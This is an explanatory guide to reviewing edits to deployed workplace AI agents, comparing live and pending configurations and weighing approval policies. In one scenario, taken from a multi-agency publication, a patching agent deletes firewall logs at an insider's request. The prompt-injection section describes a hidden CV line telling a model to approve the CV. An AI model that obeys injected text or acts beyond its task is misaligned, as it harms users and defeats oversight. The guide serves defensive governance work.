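# Reviewing changes to deployed AI agents: instructions, data access, tools and audience

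## What an agent configuration is and how a change reaches users

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools, such as a search over company files or a program that sends email. Companies use agents for routine office work. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) include an agent that checks employees' software requests against company policy and files tickets with the IT department, and another that pulls data every Friday, draws charts and writes a summary for the team.

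After an agent launches, staff often rewrite its instructions, connect more data, add tools and give more colleagues access. Any of these edits can alter what the agent does for people who had no part in the change. Reviewing a change means comparing the edited agent with the one in use and deciding whether to replace it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when the agent first goes into service. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

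### How an agent works

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy on the shared drive before trying again.

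Nobody wrote that detour in advance. The builder, the person who edits an agent, mostly sets the conditions under which the model chooses its steps, so a review of the agent focuses mainly on those conditions.

### What the configuration contains

An agent's configuration is everything an organisation sets around the model, including which model to run. Engineers often call this layer the "harness", though they define it differently. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) uses the word for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and affects things outside itself. Anthropic uses it only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and the surrounding environment separately.

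Take an imaginary company whose human resources (HR) department runs a benefits assistant. Twenty HR staff use it for questions such as how much parental leave a part-time employee has left. It reads the company's policy pages, a leave calendar and the inbox where employees' tickets arrive, and it can only reply to the person asking. Its configuration might look like this:

| Part | What it sets | In the benefits assistant |
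|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model does the work | One general-purpose model |
| Instructions | The standing text that tells the agent how to behave (the "system prompt") | Answer from the policy pages, name the page, refer disputes to an HR adviser |
| Skills | Reusable instruction files for particular jobs | A procedure for working out part-time leave |
| Data sources | The stores of information the agent can read | Policy pages, leave calendar, ticket inbox |
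| Tools | The programs the agent can call | Search in those three sources |
| Credentials | The account through which the agent reaches data and tools | One account that belongs to the assistant |
| Approval settings | Which actions wait for a person's consent | None, since there is nothing to approve |
| Schedule | When the agent starts without anyone asking | None |
| Audience | Which people and channels can start or talk to the agent | 20 HR staff, in a chat window |

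Anthropic's *Skills overview* defines a skill as a directory of instructions, scripts and other resources that the model loads for a specific task. Under Agent Skills, a format that lets different products use the same skill, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill at startup, and activates a skill when a task matches its description. The text that guides an agent during a task can therefore include pages that are not in its main instructions.

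Tools differ mainly in whether they can change anything outside the conversation. A write-capable tool can, for example by sending a message or editing a record. The benefits assistant has no write-capable tools, because its replies stay inside the conversation. Some tools come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. Another organisation often runs that server.

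The credentials an agent uses are an important part of its configuration and easy to overlook. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a builder who connects an app can either have each user sign in with their own account or set up a shared connection. With a shared connection, the agent uses an account that belongs to the builder or the agent, whoever is asking, so the limits on the user's own account no longer apply. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets builders attach their own credentials to a tool, and Microsoft warns that a user might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to no individual, and to give it only the access the agent needs.

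There are practical reasons to accept the risk. When an agent runs at night, no user is present to sign in, and Microsoft notes that scheduled agents fail when an administrator forbids stored builder credentials. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), the workplace chat program Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in, so agents there generally rely on shared connections or ones that the builder has set up. The benefits assistant also uses a shared connection. All 20 of its users can already open the calendar and the inbox, so for now the connection gives none of them any new access.

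Approval settings determine when the agent must wait for a person's approval. In OpenAI's workspace agents, the agent asks before every write action by default, but the builder can change this to "Never ask" or, in some apps, set a rule for each action. Builders can also add constraints, such as allowing the agent to send email only to addresses at one domain. These constraints limit what the agent may request from an app, but not what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, if a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", a permitted search can still return an email containing that word.

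### What the agent can do and what its instructions tell it to do

An agent's data sources, tools and credentials limit what it can do. If the benefits assistant has no tool for sending email, neither its instructions nor a user's request can make it send one. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits. Instructions, by contrast, are text that the model reads and usually follows, and they guide how the agent uses the access it has.

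The six agencies emphasize access. They write that the privileges an agent holds "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent that installs security patches broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even though that was not part of its purpose.

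The same rule can be written as an instruction to the model or enforced by the product. Anthropic gives the example of a harness that tells the model never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. As an instruction, this rule holds only as long as the model obeys it, whereas an approval setting makes the product hold the submission until somebody clicks to confirm. A reviewer who finds such a rule in a configuration should check whether it is an instruction or a setting.

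Two parts of the configuration, skills and the model, can affect both what the agent can do and how it behaves. A skill may include scripts as well as text, and a new model may be able to do more than the old one and may respond differently to the same instructions. Changes to instructions can also cause harm, even when the agent stays within its access. A single rewritten sentence could lead the benefits assistant to misstate leave entitlements to all 20 HR staff, who would pass the error on to employees.

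### Prompt injection

Other text the model reads can also interfere with its instructions. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats some of that text as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing, where a scammer uses an email to try to trick a person into giving something away. In a prompt injection, the attacker tries to trick the model into doing something its user never asked for. The attacker can do this without access to the agent, by writing something it will later read, such as a web page, a document or an email.

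In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. A human reader would recognise the CV as the thing to assess, but the model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next, with no enforced boundary between the two.

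Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form field and the database executed them. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because they have no such separation to enforce. Developers can train a model to prioritise its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter suspicious content, but he thinks these measures only make a successful attack less likely. He argues that designers should rely more on conventional software that limits what the system can do after an attack succeeds. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors live traffic for them, but also says that its combined defences do not guarantee protection.

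OpenAI cautions that hidden text can mislead a model more easily when the user's request is very broad than when it is specific. An example of a broad request is telling an agent to review one's email and take whatever action is needed.

The ticket inbox is the obvious place to inject instructions into the benefits assistant, since any employee can write to it. A successful injection could give a member of HR a false or misleading answer, but it could not send anything to anyone else, because the assistant can only reply to the person asking.

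### From draft to release

Suppose the company changes its parental leave policy, and the builder, who works in HR, rewrites the assistant's instructions so that it quotes the relevant policy page before explaining the policy. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, documents the stages such an edit goes through in its product, and they are typical enough to follow here.

The builder starts by editing a draft. Glean's *Agents draft and version* describes a draft that saves automatically as the builder types, while users stay on the live version, the configuration that the product serves them now. OpenAI's workspace agents have one draft that all editors share. If a colleague saves first, an editor who then tries to save gets a conflict message and has to load the colleague's version before continuing.

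The builder can test the draft before submitting it. Glean's *Manage drafts, versions, and rollbacks* recommends running a fixed set of test questions in a preview pane and checking that behaviour that used to work still does. For high-risk or company-wide agents, Glean suggests having a small group use a separate beta copy first.

When the builder asks to publish, the reviewer comes in. Glean's *Review and publish changes to shared agents* sets out the steps:

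1. The builder writes a short message that explains the change and submits the draft.
2. The draft becomes "ready to publish". This is the pending version: a changed configuration that awaits approval and that users do not yet see.
3. Glean emails the agent's moderator, who acts as the reviewer.
4. The moderator opens the pending version and clicks "Approve". For most agents a dialog then shows the builder's message and a summary of how the pending version differs from the live one.
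5. The moderator confirms, and the pending version becomes the live version for everyone.

If the moderator closes the dialog without confirming, nothing changes for users. The 20 HR staff take no part in this process and notice the edit only when the assistant starts quoting policy pages to them.

Administrators decide which changes need approval. In Glean, they can turn approval off, so edits go straight from draft to users. An agent can also have two live versions at once. In Microsoft 365 Copilot's Agent Builder, the agent's creator can update the copy that colleagues reach through a sharing link, while an administrator manages a separate copy in the company's agent store.

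### Rolling a change back

A released change can cause a regression, which is behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it. Glean's example is a research agent that begins to give incomplete summaries once a new version is live. The team uses the version history to restore the version from two days earlier as a draft, then publishes it so that users have a working agent again. After that, the team investigates in a separate draft why the new logic failed. Glean keeps up to 30 published versions for this purpose, and the six cyber agencies recommend versioning and rollback for any agent whose behaviour becomes unpredictable.

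A rollback may not restore everything about an earlier version of an agent. On DigitalOcean, a cloud platform, an old version works only while the resources it depends on still exist. *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* warns that a team cannot return to a version whose knowledge bases it has deleted. Glean's version history covers an agent's core workflow but not its permissions or sharing settings, so restoring last week's version does not restore last week's audience. When a builder shares an agent in Microsoft's Agent Builder, the tool can also share the underlying SharePoint files with the agent's users. If the builder later removes someone from the agent, that person can still open the files.

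A rollback also cannot recall messages the agent has already sent or reverse changes it has already made to records. For agents that write to external systems, OpenAI advises administrators to decide how they will handle review, approval, rollback and incident response before a broad rollout.

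## What a reviewer should compare between the live and the pending version

A reviewer needs both a list of the differences between the live and pending versions and the full pending configuration, because either can leave out something important. Suppose the pending version gives an email-sending tool to an agent that has been reading a confidential mailbox for a year. The list would show the new tool but not the mailbox, while the full configuration would show both. If the pending version also deletes a rule against discussing pay, only the list would show the deletion.

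A saved version of an agent often leaves out part of its configuration. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a versioned configuration that contains the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills. That configuration doesn't include the audience, so a reviewer may have to look up some of the fields below elsewhere in the product.

### Purpose, instructions and model

The reviewer should start with the agent's purpose and judge the other changes by whether they serve it. A payroll folder makes sense for an agent that explains payslips, but much less for one that explains parental leave. The comparison should show the old and new descriptions of the agent's job and name its owner, who is responsible for it. Some descriptions contain too little detail to help. Microsoft allows 80 characters for the short description of an agent that a builder submits to the company's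 catalogue, and the default text is "Built using Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Builder."

A change of owner can also change access. When an administrator gives an agent a new owner in Microsoft 365, the new owner can edit and delete the agent and open any files the previous owner uploaded, according to Microsoft. The previous owner loses all access to the agent, including read access.

The reviewer should see the old and new instructions side by side, with the changed words marked, to work out what the agent will do differently. The comparison should include instructions stored outside the main text. In OpenAI's workspace agents, a builder can attach extra instructions to a Slack channel or a schedule, and skills contain their own instructions. A reviewer who compares only the main instructions would miss, for example, a new line in a Friday schedule that tells the agent to post its results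 to the whole department.

The model field should give the exact model and its settings, such as reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers), so that the reviewer can tell whether earlier test results still apply. A label such as "default" is not enough, because the vendor may change the model behind it. In August 2026, Glean moved some customers' agents to a set of models called GPT-5.6 Luna and replaced builders' explicit choices with its own best-available choice (Glean, 2026). The move covered both live and pending versions and created no new version. A moderator who compared the two afterwards could have found the same model in both, although neither still ran on the model that the builder had tested.

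### Data sources, tools and limits on tools

A reviewer should compare data sources by individual folder, site or mailbox, because broad labels can hide what the pending version could read that the live one cannot. The "Can read" list in the Microsoft 365 admin center, for example, uses categories such as "Organization files", which covers files in SharePoint and OneDrive. If an agent already reads one SharePoint folder, adding a second would not change that category. A separate list of knowledge sources gives addresses and folder paths, and Microsoft advises administrators to check it for unfamiliar or external sources.

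A tool's name may not show everything an agent can do with it. A calendar app, for example, may let an agent list, create and delete events. The reviewer should see which of those actions the agent can use and which of them change something outside the conversation. Microsoft recommends looking more closely at tools that write data or reach external services. An MCP server that offers many tools may appear in the list as a single item, in which case the reviewer should ask for a list of those tools.

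A tool can gain actions after it is approved, when the vendor of the underlying app adds them. OpenAI advises administrators to decide beforehand whether new actions turn on automatically or wait for review. ChatGPT's general app settings include an option to enable all new actions, but OpenAI notes that workspace agents follow the controls that each agent's builder sets. A reviewer therefore has to check the individual agent rather than rely on the company-wide setting.

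The comparison should list limits on tool parameters separately, because they determine how much damage a mistaken or manipulated tool call could do. A parameter is a value the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the recipient of an email or the file to open. In OpenAI's workspace agents, a builder can restrict the agent to reading one Google Doc, and administrators can set further limits for the whole workspace. The builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, and the product generates a rule from it. The comparison should show the generated rule, since that is what the product enforces. For example, "Only email our own staff" might become a rule that allows every address at the company's domain, including those of contractors.

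### Credentials and approval settings

For each connection, the comparison should show whose account the live version uses and whose the pending version will use, so the reviewer can work out whose access limits apply. Switching from the user's account to the agent's own can widen or narrow what the agent can reach. Glean (2026) introduced this option in August as Agent Identity. An agent can act under its own service account, which administrators can limit to the tools and data it needs, while Glean separately records which user or schedule started the run. If that account has narrow access, the agent can reach less than it could when it ran under a senior executive's account. If the account has broad access, it carries the same risk as any other shared connection.

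Two versions of an agent can have different access even when their permissions have the same names. In Microsoft 365, an agent uses *delegated* permissions on behalf of a signed-in user and *application* permissions when no user is present. User.Read.All, which covers the full profiles of all users, exists in both forms, and Microsoft warns that the effective access differs between them. A comparison of names alone would miss a switch from the delegated form to the application form.

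The comparison of approval settings needs a line for each write action, with the old and new settings side by side. These settings determine which actions the agent can take before anyone sees them. One label for a whole app may be too coarse, because an agent might be allowed to create calendar events freely but need consent to delete one.

### Triggers, memory and audience

The comparison should list everything that can start the agent: a person, a schedule, a message in a channel or another program. The reviewer needs to know whether anyone will be present when it runs. In Slack, a builder can set an OpenAI workspace agent to respond only when mentioned or to every message in the channel. Switching to the second option changes one setting, but it turns colleagues' ordinary conversation into input for the agent. An API trigger lets another program start the agent with no person involved.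 If that agent needs approval before it writes anything, the reviewer should ask who will be there to give it.

Memory is what an agent stores during one run and can use in later ones. The comparison should show whether memory is on and who shares it, so the reviewer can judge whether information from one person could reach another. OpenAI gives each user a separate memory in ChatGPT, but agents in Slack have one memory per channel. A builder who adds a Slack channel therefore creates a shared memory without changing any memory setting.

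The audience field should give the number of people as well as the names of groups, and should separate those who can use the agent from those who can edit it. The reviewer can then check whether every other field still suits the people who will use the agent. The number matters because access in OpenAI's product follows current group membership, so the audience can grow while the group's name stays the same. Microsoft 365 has one list of people who may install an agent and another of people for whom the administrator installs it, and the second can include people who are not on the first. Widening the audience may also let more people see the agent's configuration. In OpenAI's workspace agents, anyone allowed to chat with an agent under its sharing settings can view its instructions and tools, so a builder should not put confidential details there.

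### Removals

Reviewers naturally look for what is new in a change, and Glean's advice on keeping a record of each version also emphasizes additions. Glean tells builders to note whether they added or removed a data source, but for tools and skills it mentions only additions.

Removing a tool usually reduces what an agent can do, but removing a safeguard increases it, even if the edit is very small. If a builder deletes an approval step, the agent gains no new tool, but it can now send or delete things that used to wait for a person. If a builder deletes the sentence "Do not give tax advice", the agent may begin to give it. If a builder deletes a constraint that limited email to one domain, the agent can email other domains, although the email tool will look the same.

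Removing a data source can also be unsafe. If the benefits assistant lost access to the policy pages, it might answer questions about leave from what the model learned in training, which could be another company's rules or an old law. The comparison should therefore give removals as much space as additions and print the deleted text in full. A reviewer who sees only "instructions updated" can't tell that a prohibition was removed.

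### A worked comparison

Suppose the builder of the benefits assistant wants employees to use it directly, without going through HR. The pending version rewrites one instruction, adds a payroll folder, adds a tool for sending email and opens the assistant to all 5,000 employees. The model and the schedule stay the same, and the assistant still has no memory between conversations. This is how a reviewer might set out the rest:

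| Part | Live version | Pending version | Questions for the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Helps HR staff answer benefits questions; an HR manager owns it | No change | Does this description fit an assistant that employees use themselves? Who will deal with their complaints? |
| Instructions | "Refer disputes to an HR adviser." | "Help the employee settle disputes, and involve an HR adviser if needed." | Who decides when an adviser is needed? What will the assistant tell someone who contests their leave balance? |
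| Data sources | Policy pages, leave calendar, ticket inbox | The same, plus a payroll folder | Which files are in the folder and its subfolders? Which benefits questions need them? Has the payroll team agreed? |
| Tools | Search in the three sources | Search in all four sources, plus "send email" | Can it attach files or forward messages? What is the email for, if the employee already gets an answer in the chat? |
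| Parameter limits | None | None | Can it write to addresses outside the company? Could it write only to the person asking? |
| Credentials | The assistant's own account | No change | Can this account open everyone's payroll records? What stops an employee from asking about a colleague's salary? |
| Approval settings | None | None | Who reads an email before it goes out? |
| Audience | 20 HR staff, in a chat window | 5,000 employees, in a chat window | May all of them see everything that the assistant's account can open, including other people's tickets? |

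The builder changed four rows, but some of the most serious questions are in rows the builder left alone. The credentials row, for example, is the same in both versions, so a list of differences would leave it out. The credentials did little harm in the live version because all 20 HR staff could already open the calendar and the inbox themselves. Most of the 5,000 employees who would use the pending version cannot, and almost none of them should be able to open the payroll folder.

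The approval settings have a similar problem. "None" was a sensible entry for an assistant that could not change anything, but the pending version adds an email tool, so the same entry means messages go out without approval. The stated purpose is also unchanged, but the pending version no longer matches it.

The builder deleted no sentence, but the pending version drops the live version's requirement that every dispute go to a person. It makes the assistant responsible for settling disputes and leaves referrals to the model's judgment. A reviewer who saw only the new sentence might well find it reasonable and even helpful, because it still mentions an HR adviser.

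Some of the changes in these rows are also riskier together than alone. Any employee can write to the ticket inbox, and the pending version would let the assistant read those messages, search payroll files and send email. A reviewer could reasonably reject this version and suggest one with fewer changes, in which employees sign in with their own accounts, and the assistant has no access to the payroll folder or the ticket inbox and answers only in the chat.

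### What review screens display

Few reviewers would draw up such a table by hand for every edit, so they depend largely on the comparison the product shows them. The vendors' help pages on these screens are mostly undated, so details may have changed. In Retell AI, a platform for building voice agents, a user who is about to publish can click "Compare" to see the draft against the last published version. One view shows both complete configurations side by side. The other lists the changes by field, counts the additions, removals and modifications at the top, and highlights individual words in long texts. The comparison also covers linked items such as knowledge bases and functions. With both views, a reviewer can spot a deleted rule and check which data sources the agent still has.

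Glean's approval dialog starts with the builder's message and a summary of how the pending version differs from the published one. Glean describes this dialog for its Auto mode agents, including those that a company manages through Git, a system for tracking changes to files. For an agent's first release, the dialog replaces the summary with a notice that there is no previous version to compare. If Glean cannot load the pending version for comparison, the dialog instead shows the notice "This version is not available for comparison".

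Glean does not say whether the moderator can still publish after the second notice. Either way, a careful moderator would stop there and open both versions separately, because the notice means only that the comparison failed, and the edit could be any size. A first release also needs a full reading, because every field is new.

Reltio, a company that sells data management software, takes the opposite approach. In Reltio's *Review and act on a publish request*, a request reaches the approver only after an automated scan of the system prompt. The approver then sees:

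- the agent's name, description and tags
- the text of its instructions
- its tools and the allowlist, which sets out what it may use
- the status of the scan and the policy category of any violation

The approver can also click "Test" and try the agent in a panel beside the request. Approval creates a version that nobody can edit, and Reltio records who made the decision. An approver who rejects the request has to enter a reason, which the builder can read.

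This gives the approver much of the pending configuration, and the chance to run the agent is valuable. But Reltio doesn't describe a comparison with the live version. If the builder of the benefits assistant had deleted the rule about disputes, the approver would see no sign in the pending instructions that it had ever existed. The approver would need to open the published version and read the two side by side to find the deletion. Reltio's list of things to review also leaves out credentials, schedules and audience.

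Microsoft 365 likewise shows the pending agent's details. An update to an existing agent appears in the administrator's list of requests as a pending update. According to Microsoft, the administrator opens the request, views the agent's details and selects "Update in store". Microsoft's undated guide to the details pane describes separate tabs for the description and instructions, the users, the data and tools, and the permissions, which together cover a good part of the configuration.

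The data and tools tab can be empty because the builder configured no sources or tools, because the type of agent does not support these fields, or because the information has not reached the admin center yet. An administrator who finds it empty should therefore ask the builder whether the agent has any data sources or tools.

Microsoft's documentation on Microsoft Learn explains how administrators find and approve pending requests, but it does not describe a side-by-side comparison with the live version. Its list of administrator actions includes publishing, rejecting and assigning a new owner, but not comparing versions. However, Microsoft tells builders that when they resubmit an approved agent, administrators "see incremental changes to facilitate faster review". It does not explain where those changes appear or which fields they cover, so administrators would need to submit a trial update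 and look at the request themselves before relying on this feature.

Microsoft offers version comparisons in related products. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced one for desktop flows in Power Automate, its tool for automating routine computer work. It shows two versions side by side and colour-codes added, modified and deleted actions. According to Microsoft, teams that build agents in Copilot Studio can also compare several versions side by side during testing. Neither feature is part of the screen where an administrator approves an agent.

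An administrator comparing two versions by hand in Microsoft 365 has to find the right pair. Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026), a June walk-through by the systems engineer Tobias Asböck, shows that the registry may list the builder's own agent and the approved copy under the same name. The builder's agent appears under "Your users" and the approved copy under "Your org". The administrator should compare the request with the approved copy, because the builder's agent may already contain the new edits. A builder who resubmits while a request is pending replaces the earlier submission, so an administrator who has already read the details should check later that they haven't changed.

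Companies that can export configurations can also compare versions themselves. OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface for auditing and record-keeping, gives administrators the full configuration of every workspace agent and a log of every change. A company could save the configuration of each version it approves and compare it with the next version's in an ordinary text-comparison program.

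## Four views on which changes need approval

A comparison as full as the one for the benefits assistant takes time, and a company may run hundreds of agents that staff edit every week. The company therefore has to decide which edits a second person must approve before users get them. There are four broad answers:

1. Approve every new version.
2. Approve only changes that widen what the agent can reach or do.
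3. Test how the agent behaves, and release changes gradually.
4. Control each action at the moment the agent takes it.

Few organisations hold strictly to any one of these views. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators approve every update but has also announced plans to automate the handling of low-risk agents.

### Approve every new version

An approval covers only the configuration the reviewer saw. If a builder later changes it, users get a version nobody has approved. Microsoft's *Configure Agent Publishing and Deployment Controls*, a guide for Microsoft 365 administrators, uses this argument to recommend a setting called update approval, which gives each new version the same scrutiny as the first release. A new version can change an agent's behaviour, data sources or permissions, so without this setting a vetted agent "could silently acquire new capabilities that were never reviewed".

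Microsoft also argues that approval limits the damage from a stolen account. Suppose an attacker gets the password of the person who builds the benefits assistant, adds a tool that sends data out of the company, and publishes it. The 20 HR staff have used the assistant for months, so they have no reason to be suspicious. If publishing also requires an administrator's approval, the attacker has to get past the administrator too. Microsoft adds that unreviewed publishing causes trouble even without an attacker, because a company can end up with dozens of agents whose access nobody has audited.

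According to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder* (2026), every update to an agent in a company's own catalogue needs a new submission and review before the store offers it. Users can keep using the previous version in the meantime. The rule applies only to the store's copy, not to the one that colleagues reach through a sharing link.

Security standards for government systems contain similar rules. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two of its controls bear directly on changes. Under CM-3, "Configuration Change Control", an organisation:

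- decides which types of change it will control
- reviews each proposed change of those types, with its effects on security and privacy in mind, and approves or rejects it
- records the decision and carries out the approved changes
- keeps the records for a set period and monitors the whole process

CM-4, "Impact Analyses", requires organizations to analyze a change's possible effects on security and privacy before making it. The analysts need the skills to understand the system, and they look at how the change might weaken existing safeguards. For example, the payroll system may let each employee open only their own record, but if the benefits assistant can read the payroll folder, employees could get around that safeguard through the assistant's account.

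NIST lists stricter options that an organisation can add. Software can block a change until the right people approve it. A security or privacy specialist can sit on the board that decides on changes, because configuration changes may have unintended side effects. The organisation can test the change in a separate environment for flaws or deliberate malice, then check after release that the safeguards still work. For selected parts of a system, NIST also describes dual authorization, in which two qualified people must approve and implement a change. It suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

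SP 800-53 is less strict than the view it seems to support, because the first step of CM-3 lets the organisation choose which types of change to control. CM-3 also doesn't have to apply to every system. In the US Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025), it covers moderate- and high-impact systems, while CM-4 also covers low-impact ones. An agency could follow both controls and still let many small edits through without formal approval.

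The catalogue also doesn't explain how to treat an agent's instructions. NIST describes changes in terms of hardware, software, firmware and configuration settings, and a sentence about parental leave wouldn't usually count as any of these. The closest match may be "operational procedures", which CM-3 also covers, since instructions tell the agent how to do a job. An organisation that wants its change control to cover instructions would do well to say so in writing.

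NIST plans to publish guidance for agents as an overlay, a set of SP 800-53 controls selected and adapted for one kind of system. As of October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents among its proposed use cases, but the drafts it offered were a concept paper and an outline on predictive AI. (The project had "AI" in its name until a September executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead.) NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places the agent volume last of five in the release order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. Until then, organisations have to work out for themselves how the general controls apply to agents.

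Requiring approval for every change delays even small fixes. *Change Management and Release Planning*, a 2026 community framework for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools, calls for approval from both a change advisory board and the compliance team, a 48-hour review period, and a tested rollback procedure for agents that serve the whole enterprise or its customers. Suppose a builder finds that the benefits assistant is telling HR staff the wrong number of leave days. Under a rule like this, the assistant would keep giving the wrong answer for two more days, even though the correction is only one sentence long.

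The framework has faster routes for such cases. If a problem in production affects customers, the firm's AI governance lead can approve a fix within two hours. For a serious security flaw, two security officers can approve one immediately, and the board reviews it within 72 hours. People in three roles can also roll an agent back without asking anyone first, as long as they document it within a day. The rollback rule makes sense even for someone who wants every version approved, because the older version has already been through review.

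Even in a heavily regulated industry, *Change Management and Release Planning* does not apply the full process to every agent. A team's shared agent needs a manager's approval, and a personal agent needs only basic documentation.

Reviewers who approve dozens of trivial edits may also stop reading closely, a problem often called approval fatigue. Adding a second approver may not help much, according to *The Prompt Author Identity Problem* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co. Its argument is that reviewers of a changed prompt disagree about what the change is, because engineers treat the text as code while others treat it as a specification. The post says that whichever two people are free then approve something neither fully understands. It offers this as an observation about software teams, without data.

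People who want every version approved have a good reason not to exempt trivial edits, because somebody, usually the builder, would have to decide which edits were trivial before the review. In the pending version of the benefits assistant, the new sentence about disputes looks like a friendlier way of saying the same thing, so a builder would probably have filed it as a change of wording. If every version is reviewed, a reviewer with a good comparison screen can still approve a spelling correction in seconds.

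### Approve only changes that widen reach or power

The alternative is to save reviewers' time for the edits that could do the most damage. If an edit doesn't change the agent's data sources, tools, credentials, approval settings or audience, the worst result is something the agent could have done before the edit. On this view, a company should let builders improve wording freely and require approval for changes such as adding a payroll folder.

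GitLab, which makes software for developers, defends a version of this for its own staff in *Prompts are Process*. Under its policy of "guided creation", anyone may build a prompt, skill or agent for personal use, but it needs an owner and a review before it becomes the shared version for a department or the company. GitLab also considered having a central team build everything and other staff only use it, or sharing anything one person built with everyone by default. Guided creation lets staff experiment, as GitLab wants, and requires a check before other people start to depend on the result.

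GitLab's main concern is management more than security. A prompt is a set of instructions for doing a job, so GitLab treats a shared prompt as a company process that somebody should be accountable for. Otherwise a company might discover after six months that an agent has taught a hundred people to do something their department head never agreed to. GitLab responds to the charge of bureaucracy with an example from sales. If each salesperson keeps a private prompt for preparing calls, a vice president who wants to change the sales approach has no single prompt to edit. With one shared version, an edit reaches everyone the next time they use it.

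That answer works best for the first step from personal to shared use. In the process GitLab describes, the owner of a shared version edits it on a separate branch, gets a review and then merges the changes, which is close to approving every version. GitLab also asks for heavier review before sharing anything that involves sensitive data, regulated work or commitments to customers.

Glean lets administrators decide how large an agent's audience has to be before changes need approval. They choose one of three settings:

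| Setting | Changes that need approval | Would an edit to the benefits assistant, with its 20 users, need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | No |
| When shared with the entire company only | Changes to agents that the whole company can use | No |
| When shared with specific people or the entire company | Changes to any shared agent | Yes |

These settings depend on how many people the agent serves, not on what the edit does. Under the middle setting, a builder could add the payroll folder to the benefits assistant without approval because only 20 people use it, but a builder who corrected a spelling mistake in a company-wide agent would have to wait for a moderator. Glean's thresholds would therefore need to be combined with other controls to catch changes in what the agent can read or do.

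Glean has some of those other controls. Glean (2025) announced in October that administrators could limit, by user or department, who may add particular actions to agents. For example, someone outside the finance department might be unable to add an action that edits invoices. The limit applies only to building, so other employees can still run the action in an agent that a colleague has shared with them. The same release let administrators decide separately whether ordinary members may share agents with individual teammates, with departments or with the whole company.

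According to GitLab's *Governance posture*, ordinary members in Glean can by default create agents and share them with individual teammates, but can't publish them or share them with everyone. The builder of the benefits assistant could therefore share it with a colleague in HR without asking, but would need someone with wider rights to open it to 5,000 employees. GitLab found that these defaults already matched its own policy.

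Other products may not be able to enforce such a boundary. GitLab reports that in Anthropic's Claude, connectors to outside data are either on or off for the whole organisation, and staff also share skills at the organisation level. GitLab therefore relies on each department's skill owners to keep skills inside the department, and warns staff not to assume that the software will.

Users with Glean's Agent Creator role can publish any agent they can edit, including company-wide ones, whichever approval threshold the administrator picks. A company might reasonably give the role to a few trained builders so they can work without waiting for approval. But an attacker who took over one of their accounts could change a company-wide agent and publish it at once, without the second person that Microsoft's argument about stolen accounts relies on. Anyone checking how strict a company's approval policy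 is therefore needs to know how many people hold the role.

Microsoft has tried to sort changes by how much power they give an agent instead of by who can use it. Microsoft (2025) announced in September 2025 that the admin center would show a risk level for each permission an agent requests. It also planned automation for November to make low-risk agents quicker to enable. The automation may have taken longer. A later Microsoft message, reproduced in itelio's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*, still describes rule-based automation as planned for a future update.

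A risk level for each permission would help an administrator find the serious ones quickly. It is less useful for judging what several permissions allow together, or for identifying an old permission that becomes dangerous when the audience grows. The benefits assistant's account has the same access in the live and pending versions, so a rule that checked only for new high-risk permissions might not flag the assistant's larger audience of 5,000 people.

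Medical device regulation offers a more careful way to exempt changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before manufacturers may sell them, and software that uses AI tends to change after that. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can get a set of changes reviewed in advance. The plan contains the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

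An HR department could write a similar plan for the benefits assistant. It might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the HR department might write |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Replace a policy page when HR publishes a new edition. Change the instructions only to update page names and dates. |
| Method | Run 40 fixed questions about leave on the edited assistant. Publish only if every answer agrees with the new page. |
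| Impact | A wrong answer could mislead HR staff about an employee's leave. The assistant cannot send messages or change records. |

A reviewer would approve this plan once, and the builder could then keep the policy pages current without waiting. The payroll folder, the email tool and the new sentence about disputes are not in the plan, so they would still need a review.

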